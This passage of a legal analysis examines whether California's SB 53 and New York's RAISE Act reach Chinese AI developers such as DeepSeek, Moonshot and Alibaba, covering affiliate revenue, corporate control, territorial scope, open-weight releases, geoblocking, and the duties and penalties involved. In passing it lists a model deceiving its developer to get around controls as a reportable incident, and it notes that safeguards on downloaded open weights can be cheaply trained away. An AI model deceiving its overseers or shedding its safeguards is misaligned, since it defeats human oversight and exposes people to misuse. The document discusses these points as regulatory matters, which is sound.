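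High-Flyer, a hedge fund manager, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its early research. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, owned a majority of both companies in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). If he controls both, they are under common control and therefore affiliates, even if neither owns shares in the other. Common control by an individual counts because New York's definition of a person begins with "an individual", and "person" has the same ordinary meaning in California.

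**Who controls DeepSeek.** Chinese registration records changed on 17 November 2026, after the second funding round. DeepSeek's main company now has five shareholders, which 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists:

- Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership, with 49.70%
- Liang himself, with 25.60%
- Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership for the new investors, with 17.27%
- Hangzhou Chengli, another partnership, with 7.04%
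- The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which is state-backed, with 0.39%

Liang directly owns only a quarter of the company, but IT之家 reports that his direct and indirect stakes total about 67.42%. Most of his indirect stake must be held through Ningbo Cheng'en, because even if he owned all of Hangzhou Chengli, he would need about 70% of Ningbo Cheng'en to reach that total.

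Liang has more control over DeepSeek than his stake alone would give him. Hangzhou Chengyan has 31 outside investors, including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China Mobile. A company 99% owned by Liang manages the partnership, though it holds only 0.0001% of it. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that the investors have no votes in DeepSeek. Investors in the first round, in June, also got no votes, except for the state fund. Liang would control DeepSeek under any of the usual definitions.

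Tencent's revenue doesn't count toward DeepSeek's total. Tencent has invested about 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek over the two rounds, but its share of Hangzhou Chengyan amounts to only 1.65% of DeepSeek, and its first-round stake is also small.

The only public figure for High-Flyer's 2025 revenue is an estimate by Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund company, who told Bloomberg that it could have been more than $700 million. Li assumed that High-Flyer charges a management fee of 1% of the money in its funds and a performance fee of 20% of the gains.

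The estimate is easy to reproduce. High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan, and its funds returned 56.6% on average. If the 70 billion is the amount at the end of the year, and nobody added or withdrew money, the funds began with about 44.7 billion and gained 25.3 billion:

- management fee: 1% × 70 billion = 0.7 billion yuan
- performance fee: 20% × 25.3 billion = 5.1 billion yuan
- total: 5.8 billion yuan, or about $800 million

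On these assumptions, High-Flyer's revenue alone is well above $500 million, so DeepSeek's $7 million doesn't change the result. DeepSeek would count as a large frontier developer in California throughout 2026 if it had trained a frontier model, but its published models are well below the compute threshold.

The weak point is the assumption that High-Flyer earns fees on all the money it manages. It stopped taking outside money a few years ago, and some of what it manages may belong to Liang, his staff or the firm. If it earned no fees on about two fifths of the money, the total would fall below $500 million. High-Flyer might also have trading profits on its own capital, and neither law specifies whether such profits count as gross revenue. I still think the combined group exceeded $500 million in 2025, but a state would need better evidence than Li's estimate to prove it.

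Performance fees depend on the stock market, so High-Flyer's revenue can fall sharply in a bad year. If its funds made no gains, the same 70 billion yuan under management would earn only the 0.7 billion yuan management fee, or about $104 million. In principle, a fall in Chinese share prices could move an AI developer into a lower tier under the California and New York laws.

By 2026, however, DeepSeek had substantial revenue of its own. In September its annualized revenue reached $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. In August the company had raised its prices to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their former level. If DeepSeek earned revenue at the $1 billion annual rate, or about $83 million a month, for the last four months of 2026, it would take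 in $333 million on top of the $71 million from January to July. August would add at most about $83 million, so the total for the year would be between $404 million and $487 million.

DeepSeek's own 2026 revenue is probably a little below the $500 million threshold, unless its growth continued through the autumn. Adding just High-Flyer's management fee would put the group above it. The hedge fund matters less than it did in 2025, but it may still determine whether the group meets the revenue test for 2027, the first year in which both laws apply.

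DeepSeek could argue that it and High-Flyer are separate businesses, because High-Flyer has its own chief executive, Simon Lu, and sells investment products. But a person can control a company without managing it day to day, and the definition does not require affiliates to be in the same industry.

The purpose of the test also supports counting High-Flyer. Adding up affiliates' revenue keeps a rich group from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. High-Flyer's money has been important to DeepSeek from the start. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang personally supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan in the first funding round.

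He could break the link by selling his majority stake in High-Flyer, but it is unclear whether that would help immediately. The laws count the preceding year's revenue of a developer and "its affiliates" without saying whether a company must be an affiliate now or have been one during that year.

### Alibaba's stake in Moonshot

Alibaba invested about $800 million in Moonshot for a stake of about 36%, according to Alibaba's annual report for the year to March 2024. Later funding rounds have presumably reduced that share. If Alibaba controlled Moonshot, Alibaba's revenue of more than $130 billion would count toward the $500 million threshold, and Moonshot would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model.

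A stake of that size does not usually give an investor control. The other shareholders can outvote Alibaba, and Moonshot's founders run the company. Large investors often negotiate a veto over decisions such as a merger or the sale of new shares, but a veto does not let them choose the company's products or appoint its managers.

A minority stake can amount to control. If the remaining shares are spread among many small holders who rarely vote, 30% may be enough to win every election of directors. A contract can also give an investor the right to appoint most of the board. Nothing public suggests that Alibaba has such rights at Moonshot, but private companies rarely publish their agreements with investors.

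New York could reach a different answer if its AI office presumed that a company holding 10% of a developer's votes controls it. If Alibaba still held 10% of Moonshot's votes, Moonshot would then have to show that Alibaba did not control it. The rule would also affect American companies, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft have bought large stakes in AI developers, but it would matter less to them because the leading American developers have more than $500 million in revenue of their own.

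### State-run laboratories

Both laws apply to a "person", which is a simple test for a private company, but some Chinese models come from organizations closer to the government. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which makes the Intern models, is a government-backed research institute. China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, trains its own language models and invested in DeepSeek's second round.

New York's list of persons, which includes companies, ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is also nongovernmental. A laboratory that is part of a Chinese ministry would then be outside the whole RAISE Act, including its lighter duties, however large its models were.

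State-owned companies are harder to classify. China Telecom is plainly a company, and the list does not distinguish companies by who owns their shares. China Telecom could argue that a company under state control is not a nongovernmental organization. Treating it as a company seems the better reading, because it sells phone contracts and has public shareholders. A research institute that depends on government grants has a stronger claim to be governmental. DeepSeek has almost no such claim, since the state fund owns less than half a percent of it.

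SB 53 does not define "person", so California would have to rely on general principles. Its courts sometimes read the word to exclude the state's own agencies, mainly where including them would interfere with the state's sovereign powers. That reasoning does not obviously protect a foreign government. In *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign state was a "person" that could sue under American antitrust law. The case shows that the word can include a foreign government, although being allowed to sue under a statute is different from having duties under it. Sovereign immunity is a separate obstacle to any lawsuit.

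The definition also affects the revenue count. China's government controls China Telecom, China Mobile and thousands of other businesses. If the government counts as a person, all of them are under common control, and a small state-owned AI company could have the revenue of the entire state sector added to its own. New York's law probably prevents this, because affiliates must be linked through a person and the government isn't one under its definition. California's law leaves the argument open, though a court would probably be reluctant to accept such a sweeping result.

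A state laboratory that sells nothing may have a budget of billions of yuan but no revenue in the ordinary sense. Unless grants count as revenue, it would stay in California's lighter tier.

### Checking revenue and control from outside

Ownership is the easier of the two to check. China's public company register lists every company's shareholders and the capital each has promised, and commercial services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha trace the chain through several layers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) describes how journalists worked out DeepSeek's new structure this way within days, before the company had disclosed anything about the funding round.

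The register does not show private voting agreements. In many Chinese internet groups, a parent company in the Cayman Islands controls the Chinese business through contracts, while the register names a few individuals as that business's owners. For these groups, the register may reveal little about who is in charge.

Revenue is much harder to check, because a private company doesn't have to publish it. The 2026 figures for DeepSeek come from people who spoke to reporters, and the $1 billion figure comes from a meeting with investors whose participants, according to 张, had to accept strict confidentiality terms. Such reports are good enough for a journalist or an analyst, but to win a penalty, a state would need accounts, bank records or a witness, and most of those are in China.

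New York's disclosure rule will be of limited help because it applies only to large frontier developers. Those that are privately held must give the state a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, but a company that believes it is below the $500 million threshold will not file.

A stock market listing is the most promising source of the information needed for the revenue test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) relays a Reuters report that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai. The company planned to finish its accounts by the end of December 2026 and apply around the new year, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. A Chinese prospectus must give several years of revenue, name the person who ultimately controls the company and describe that person's other businesses. DeepSeek's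 prospectus would therefore have to cover High-Flyer, and could give California and New York most of the information they need.

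## Offering a model in California or New York, including open weights

A Chinese company deploys its model in California or New York if it lets people there use its chatbot or sells them access to the model for use in their own software. Publishing open weights is also deployment under both laws, but where that deployment happens is harder to determine, because the developer uploads one set of files for the whole world and usually doesn't know who downloads them. New York's law probably still covers a published model, because it also applies to models "operating" in the state, and anyone there with a large enough computer can run a copy.

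None of the models discussed below is known to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The examples show how the laws would apply if the same company offered a larger model in the same way.

### New York's clause and California's silence

Section 1425 of the RAISE Act limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Any one of the three is enough, so the act can apply to a model trained entirely in China. The words "in part" mean that a worldwide release can count. The test applies to each model separately. If ByteDance trained two frontier models, sold one to New Yorkers and kept the other for its Chinese apps, the act would apply only to the first.

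SB 53 has no such geographic limit. Both laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and neither definition specifies where the third party must be. Taken literally, SB 53 would apply to a Shanghai company that trained a frontier model in Inner Mongolia and sold it only to Chinese banks.

California has been more explicit about geographic reach in other AI laws. SB 942, a 2024 law on labeling AI-generated images, video and audio, covers systems that have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. AB 2013, also from 2024, requires a summary of the training data for generative AI systems that Californians can use. AB 853, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, extends SB 942 to websites from which California residents can download a model's weights.

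SB 53's silence on its territorial reach is unlikely to decide a case, because California's courts have a default rule for laws that leave the question open. The state could argue that the legislature knew how to write a territorial limit and chose not to, while a Chinese developer could argue that it also knew how to cover any system that Californians can access.

### The presumption against extraterritorial reach

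California courts presume that a state law does not govern events outside the state, unless its wording, purpose, subject or history shows that the legislature intended it to. The leading modern case is *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona, and worked mostly in other states but sometimes in California, sued Oracle, then based in California, for overtime pay. The state's supreme court held that California's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they had worked in California. It refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to their work elsewhere, even though Oracle had decided, mainly at its California headquarters, not to pay them overtime.

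The court looked at where Oracle broke the law rather than where its managers made the decision. This suggests that SB 53 can apply to the release of a model that a company makes available to people in California, even if the company decided in Hangzhou to release it.

*Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) is closer to the case of a chatbot. Brokers in Georgia recorded calls with clients in California without telling them, which Georgia law allowed. Because the clients were in California, the California Supreme Court applied that state's rule that everyone on a call must consent to being recorded. Someone in Oakland who types a question to a chatbot on a server in China is in much the same position as those clients.

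New York's courts apply a similar presumption. In *Global Reinsurance v. Equitas* (2012), the New York branch of a German reinsurer accused companies in London of conspiring to restrict competition in the London market. The state's highest court held that New York's antitrust law did not reach the conspiracy, even though the branch had felt the effects in New York. Such a claim would have to be very closely tied to harm to competition in New York.

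*Goshen v. Mutual Life* (2002) concerned New York's ban on deceptive business practices, which, like the RAISE Act, is part of the state's General Business Law. A Florida man had bought life insurance in Florida from a New York company, which had allegedly planned its misleading sales campaign in New York. The same court dismissed his claim because the deception itself had happened in Florida.

*Goshen* would help New York against a Chinese developer that sold a subscription to a customer in Albany, because the sale is a transaction in New York wherever the seller planned it. *Global Reinsurance* would help a developer whose model file someone in Albany copied from a public website, since that looks more like foreign conduct with an effect in New York. But the RAISE Act has its own territorial clause, so the two cases can only help a court interpret that clause.

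The presumption matters more in California because SB 53 has no territorial clause. The presumption would exclude the Shanghai company that sells only to Chinese banks. It would probably also exclude a frontier model that Alibaba used only in its own Hangzhou offices, although some of SB 53's duties cover internal use and begin before any release.

The outcome is less certain for a company that offers one frontier model in California and keeps another in China. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for its frontier models and doesn't limit that requirement to models available in California. A court could require the framework to cover both models, or it could apply the presumption to each model separately and reach the same result as New York's clause.

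### Chatbots and paid access

DeepSeek serves American users directly from China. According to its terms of use, updated in March (DeepSeek, 2026), one company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd., owns and operates the website, the apps and the application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Its privacy policy (DeepSeek, 2026) states that the company collects, processes and stores users' data in China. The policy names representatives for users in the European Union and the United Kingdom, but none for the United States.

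*DeepSeek and the China data question*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes the same arrangement in Europe. Data goes straight from the user to servers in China, with no local company in between.

Moonshot's American users have contracted with a company in Singapore. Moonshot AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force from 21 January, names Moonshot AI PTE. LTD. and its affiliates as the provider of the Kimi chatbot. According to Moonshot AI's K3 model card, Moonshot offers the K3 API on a separate website. The card does not name the company that API customers contract with.

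Alibaba is the only one of the three that contracts with US customers through an American company. Alibaba Cloud launched Qwen Cloud, a platform that sells access to AI models, globally on 26 May 2026. Under the *Qwen Cloud Customer Agreement* (2026), customers who live in the United States or have a billing address there contract with Alibaba Cloud US LLC.

| Developer | Service | Contracting company for US users | Contract law | Disputes |
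|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Chatbot and API | Hangzhou DeepSeek, China | Chinese | Courts in Hangzhou |
| Moonshot | Kimi chatbot | Moonshot AI PTE. LTD., Singapore (terms of January 2026) | Singapore | Arbitration in Singapore |
| Moonshot | API | Unconfirmed | – | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen Cloud | Alibaba Cloud US LLC, Delaware address | Singapore, by default | Arbitration in Singapore, by default |

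The last two columns matter less than they might seem to, because a contract can determine which law governs a dispute between DeepSeek and its customer but cannot release DeepSeek from a duty it owes to New York State.

When someone in Queens opens a DeepSeek account, DeepSeek deploys a model, because it makes the model available to a third party for use. The computing takes place in China, so the model does not operate in New York, but DeepSeek makes it available to someone there. DeepSeek can know where that person is because, according to its privacy policy, it collects IP addresses and location data.

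In *People v. World Interactive Gaming* (1999), a New York trial court held that people in New York who bet at an online casino licensed in Antigua were gambling in New York, because they placed their bets there. The casino's operators had argued that the gambling took place in Antigua, where it was legal. Although the case concerned gambling law and the casino's parent company had an office on Long Island, the court's reasoning about where an online service reaches its customer applies well to a chatbot.

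The result is the same for the API when the customer is in the state. A Brooklyn software company that builds DeepSeek's model into its own product is a third party, and its product is what the definition calls a "combination with other software".

The act may still cover DeepSeek's model if the software company is in Texas and only its users are in Brooklyn. DeepSeek would have no customer of its own in New York, but section 1425 does not specify who must deploy the model, and the Texas company makes it available to people in New York through its product. DeepSeek would still have the developer's duties because it trained the model.

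DeepSeek's contract cannot change this either. The company's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) describes the API as a neutral, basic service and makes customers responsible for the products they build with it. Those terms can settle who pays when a product causes harm, but the RAISE Act and SB 53 put their duties on whoever trained the model. An earlier version (DeepSeek, 2025) named a sister company in Beijing as joint owner of the platform, which would not change the analysis.

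### Alibaba's American subsidiary

Alibaba's arrangement raises the question of which company in a group deploys a model. It also moves some of the computing to the United States.

Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes*, a guide for customers of its Model Studio service, lists one American region, in Virginia. Alibaba receives and stores a customer's request in Virginia, forwards it to the computers that run the model, and returns the answer through Virginia. Customers choose whether those computers can be anywhere in the world or only in the United States.

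A customer in Manhattan who uses this region reaches the model through Virginia. That should still count as deployment in New York, for the same reason as with DeepSeek's app. Whether the model also operates in New York or California depends on where the computers are. Alibaba Cloud's *Select region and deployment mode* (2026), an earlier version of the guide, says that the American setting keeps computing in the United States, but doesn't name the states. Alibaba Cloud has long had data centers in Silicon Valley. If it runs Qwen models there, California would be regulating activity within its own borders, and the presumption would do little to help Alibaba.

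Alibaba could argue that neither its American subsidiary nor the Chinese company that trained the model meets the whole test. The subsidiary deploys the model but did not train it, so it is not a frontier developer. The Chinese company has no American customers, so it deploys nothing in the United States. If a court accepted both points, neither company would have to comply.

This argument is weak because the company that trained the model also supplied it for sale to Americans. If the subsidiary counts as a third party, supplying the model to it was already deployment. If it does not, the customer is the third party, and the trainer deployed the model to the customer through its subsidiary. New York's definition of a person also supports the state, because it includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which describes companies that work together to train and sell one model. California's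 law lacks that definition, so a court there would have to apply the ordinary rules on when one company acts as another's agent. The same reasoning applies to Moonshot and its company in Singapore.

### Publishing the weights of Kimi K3

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The files, which total 1.56 terabytes according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The model card also links to ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China.

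K3 is very probably below the compute threshold. If it were above the threshold, publishing its weights would fit the definition of deployment better than running a chatbot does. The definition lists using a model, modifying it, copying it and combining it with other software. Someone who downloads the weights can do all four, while someone who chats with Kimi can only use the model.

Both laws exempt giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This protects early access for testers, but it would not cover K3, because Moonshot's model card offers the weights for "research, deployment, and further innovation".

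For California, the only remaining obstacle is the presumption. New York would have to show that K3 was deployed there. If a Moonshot employee in Beijing uploads the files to Hugging Face and a researcher in Albany downloads them a week later, has Moonshot deployed K3 in New York?

New York's argument starts from the definition, which depends on availability. K3 is as available in Albany as in Beijing, and the act covers deployment that occurs only "in part" in the state. Moonshot also wants American users. Its model card is in English, and Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* reports that the company is asking large American cloud providers for a share of what they earn from K3. The opposite view would also let an American developer avoid the act by sending an employee to Toronto to upload its weights.

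Moonshot would answer that deploying is an act by the developer, and that it acted only in Beijing. It did not choose the researcher in Albany and may never learn of the download. It could cite *Firth v. State of New York* (2002), in which the state's highest court held that a report on a government website was published once, when the government posted it, not each time someone read it. *Firth* concerned the deadline for a defamation suit, but it supports the idea that Moonshot's part ended with the upload. Moonshot could also cite *Global Reinsurance*, in which the court held that effects felt in New York were not enough to apply New York law to foreign conduct.

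Moonshot's best argument is that New York's reading gives section 1425's territorial clause little effect. If publishing weights anywhere deploys the model everywhere, the clause excludes no open-weight model. But it would still exclude models that a company keeps for internal use in China and closed models that it sells only there.

New York has the better argument. The legislature defined deployment by what other people can do with a model, and people in New York can do as much with K3 as people anywhere else. New York's case would be weaker against a university laboratory in China that posted a model only on ModelScope, described it only in Chinese, and did not seek foreign users.

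The definition requires only that the developer make the model available, so K3 would count as deployed in New York even before anyone there downloaded it. A cautious court might require an actual download, but for a well-known model that would likely happen within hours. Downloading all of K3 takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

New York could also argue that Hugging Face, which is based in New York City, is itself the third party, so Moonshot gave the weights to a New York company. A court might be reluctant to rely on this, because the result would then depend on where a website has its office. The court could also treat Hugging Face as a carrier that passes files from publisher to user.

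New York's new AI office could settle much of this in advance by using its rulemaking power to define when a published model is deployed in the state. A court could still reject a definition that went beyond the act.

### Copies that other people run

Because New York's law uses the word "operating", it may cover a model running in the state even if its developer does nothing there. Section 1425 does not specify who must run the model. If a bank in Manhattan runs K3 on its own server, a copy of K3 is operating in New York.

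A bank could do this today. A copy of the model card in Dell's section of Hugging Face lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as suitable for K3. Eight of those chips have more than two terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the model. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few customers to run K3 on their own equipment. Most will probably use a host. Databricks, a data company in San Francisco, already offers Kimi models to its customers under its own terms. A host with servers in New York would bring the model into the state just as the bank would.

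Moonshot could reply by pointing to section 1428 of the act. In the text published by the New York State Senate, that section prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. There, "operating" refers to something the developer does. Moonshot would argue that the same three words have the same meaning in section 1425, so a copy operated by someone else doesn't count.

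The wording of the two sections differs enough to make this doubtful. Section 1425 refers to models that are "operating", not to models that a developer operates. Section 1428 sets penalties for "any person" who operates a large frontier model in the state without the required filing, which suggests the drafters thought people other than developers could operate models. On balance, the broader reading follows the text more closely, though a court might hesitate to let an unrelated party's decision bring a foreign company under the act.

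On that reading, the bank's copy would bring K3 under the act, and Moonshot would have the duties of a frontier developer because it trained the model. This leaves open whether the bank or a host also has duties.

A frontier developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, but the first copy might not run in New York until weeks later. In that case, the report would have been due before the act applied to the model. Moonshot could hardly complain of surprise, because it published K3 expecting Americans to run it. A small foreign laboratory whose model unexpectedly became popular would have a stronger complaint.

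Section 1428 requires a disclosure statement only from a large frontier developer that itself develops, deploys or operates a model in the state. If a court decided that publishing the weights did not count as deploying the model in New York, the bank's copy could bring K3 under the act without requiring Moonshot to file a statement.

SB 53 does not use the word "operating", but a copy running in San Francisco is still evidence that the developer's release reached California, especially if the developer earns money from it. If a cloud company in California paid Moonshot a share of its revenue from K3, Moonshot would have trouble arguing that it released the model only in China.

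### Blocking users, excluding them and withdrawing the model

A developer could try to avoid the two laws by keeping its models out of both states. This is feasible for a closed model. It is much harder for a model with open weights, and may be impossible in New York.

A website can geoblock visitors by estimating their location from their IP address and refusing service. Pornhub does this in many American states that require age checks. DeepSeek could do the same, and its terms don't guarantee that its services will be available in every jurisdiction. Alibaba already assigns customers to different subsidiaries by residence or billing address. A phone app is somewhat harder to restrict by state because the big app stores are organized by country, so the app itself would have to check the user's state.

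Some users would get around a block with a virtual private network, which hides their location, but a developer that makes a serious effort to keep New Yorkers out can still fairly claim that it isn't making the model available to them. A token effort would not be enough. The casino in *World Interactive Gaming* turned away people who gave a New York address but accepted the same people if they entered a Nevada address, and the court rejected this defense.

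Effectively blocking users in New York would take a closed model outside that state's law, as long as nobody deployed or ran it there through another company's product. In California, the result would depend on the presumption against extraterritoriality. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, so blocking Californians would not change the company's status under the text, but it would remove the best reason for treating the company's conduct as occurring in California.

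Chinese developers have already used licences that exclude users in certain territories. Tencent's licence for several Hunyuan models does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The American company Meta similarly withheld the rights to some of its Llama models from companies and individuals based in the European Union. Moonshot's licence for K3 has no territorial exclusion. It instead requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI releases.

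A licence that excluded New York would show that Moonshot did not intend to deploy the model there. But the file would be just as easy to download, and the definition depends on whether the developer makes the model available. The exclusion would be more convincing if Moonshot also used Hugging Face's option to require access requests and rejected those from New York. Even then, if someone in Albany broke the licence and ran a copy, K3 would be operating in New York. Holding Moonshot responsible for a copy it had forbidden would be harsh, so a court might read "operating" more narrowly.

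If Moonshot deleted K3's weights from Hugging Face and ModelScope, it would stop making them available, but it could not delete the copies that other people had already downloaded. Many of those people could legally keep running the model, and some would probably post it again, so K3 could continue operating in New York for years. Withdrawing the weights would not excuse an earlier failure to publish a report, because each law requires the report by the time of deployment.

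The date could still matter for New York, because Moonshot published K3 five months before the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If publishing weights is a single act, as *Firth* suggests, Moonshot deployed K3 before the law applied. If deployment continues for as long as the files are online, K3 will still be deployed in New York when the Act takes effect. Deleting the files before then would remove that argument, but other copies could still be operating in the state.

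## What a covered Chinese developer would have to publish and report

A Chinese developer that met the compute test but not the revenue test would have little to write. It would have to produce a seven-item report on each new model, and Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 already contains most of those items. A developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue would also have to explain how it handles catastrophic risk. Only developers that meet both tests face the laws' civil penalties.

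### The duties in two tiers

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment |
| Incident reports | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| No false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Every frontier developer | Yes | No |
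| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Reports on risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | No | Every two years |
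| Share of the AI office's costs | Large frontier developers | No | Yes |

**The transparency report** must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on its use. The developer must also publish a report for a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model.

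The list does not include training compute, so a developer could comply fully without confirming that its model took more than 10^26 operations. The reports will therefore do little to help outsiders work out which developers the laws cover.

**Incident reports.** Both laws define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
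- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California's law requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York's requires a report within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Under either law, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

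These deadlines suit a company that runs its own model and keeps logs. Moonshot can't see what people do with downloaded copies of K3, so it might learn of an incident from the news. Both states also accept reports from the public.

The bar for a reportable incident is high. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to press accounts the committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's known models are below the compute threshold, so DeepSeek had no duty to report. Even if this had been a frontier model, the attack would probably have counted as a materialized catastrophic risk only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage and the model acted without meaningful human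 oversight.

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

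Both laws let the company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, then require it to follow the document it writes. A company that promises little therefore has few commitments it could violate.

Safeguards are the hardest subject for a developer of open-weight models to address. Anthropic and OpenAI can block dangerous requests on their own servers, but anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing them. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. To write an honest framework, the developer would have to assess how the model would behave without safeguards.

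Developers may redact their documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or when another federal or state law requires it. They must usually explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Foreign law is not a ground for redaction, so if Beijing ordered DeepSeek to keep a test result secret, DeepSeek could redact it only if one of the permitted grounds also applied, such as trade secrets.

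### New York's disclosure statement and fee

New York also requires large frontier developers to identify themselves and their owners. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, requires them to file a disclosure statement with the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names, main address, New York offices and three contacts for official questions. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners.

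A privately held company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company needs to list only owners of 50% or more.

DeepSeek's list would include four of its five registered shareholders but not the state-backed fund, whose stake is far below 5%. Because the rule concerns beneficial ownership, DeepSeek would probably also have to name the people behind the partnerships, above all Liang. If it goes public in Shanghai, the higher threshold for listed companies will apply, and Liang may be the only owner it has to name. A filing by Moonshot would show whether Alibaba still owns at least 5% of it. Z.ai and MiniMax would have to name only a majority owner, if they have one, because they already trade in Hong Kong and the act doesn't require an American listing.

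Large frontier developers must also pay for the office. The act divides the office's costs among them in "pro rata shares" but does not specify what the shares are based on. Shares based on revenue would put most of the cost on the largest groups, while equal shares would make a company with $501 million in revenue pay as much as Google.

The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. If a Chinese developer is missing from it, readers won't be able to tell whether the company is breaking the law or is below one of the thresholds.

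### The gap in penalties

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, depending on how serious the violation is. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under both laws, a developer commits a violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework.

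After notice and a hearing, New York's AI office can separately impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer lacks a disclosure statement, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

New York's act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, and the attorney general's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT, instead describes fines as starting at $1 million and lists the penalties among the provisions for all frontier developers.

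Suppose Alibaba deployed a frontier model in both states in 2027 without a framework or a transparency report, and filed nothing in New York for a year. If each missing document is one violation, the maximum would be:

- California: 2 × $1 million = $2 million
- New York: $1 million + $3 million = $4 million
- New York's daily penalty: 365 × $1,000 = $365,000

In the year to March 2025, the Alibaba group took in that $6.4 million in revenue about every 25 minutes. Neither law addresses whether each day without a document is a new violation, and the total could be much higher if a court treated it as one.

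A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has binding duties, but neither act imposes a civil penalty on it for the same omissions. A state might still try to sue it under another statute.

The exception is California's whistleblower rule, which applies to frontier developers of any size. SB 53 bars them from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Those employees can sue, and the court can award their legal fees. The rule would matter most for a Chinese company with safety staff in California, since the presumption against extraterritorial reach would probably exclude employees in Beijing or Hangzhou.

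### Kimi K3's model card and the seven items

K3 is very probably below the compute threshold, in which case Moonshot doesn't have to publish or report any of this for it. K3's model card still shows how much a Chinese developer's normal practice would have to change. The table compares the card with the seven items.

| Item | Kimi K3's card | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Link to the homepage | Yes |
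| Means of contact | Support email address | Yes |
| Release date | Not given | No |
| Languages | Not given | No |
| Kinds of output | "Text, Image", without separating input from output | Unclear |
| Intended uses | Coding, knowledge work and reasoning, for research and deployment | Probably |
| Restrictions on use | Link to the licence | Probably |

Moonshot could supply the date and the languages in one line. K3's output types are nearly clear already, because its Hugging Face page labels it as a model that takes images and text and produces text.

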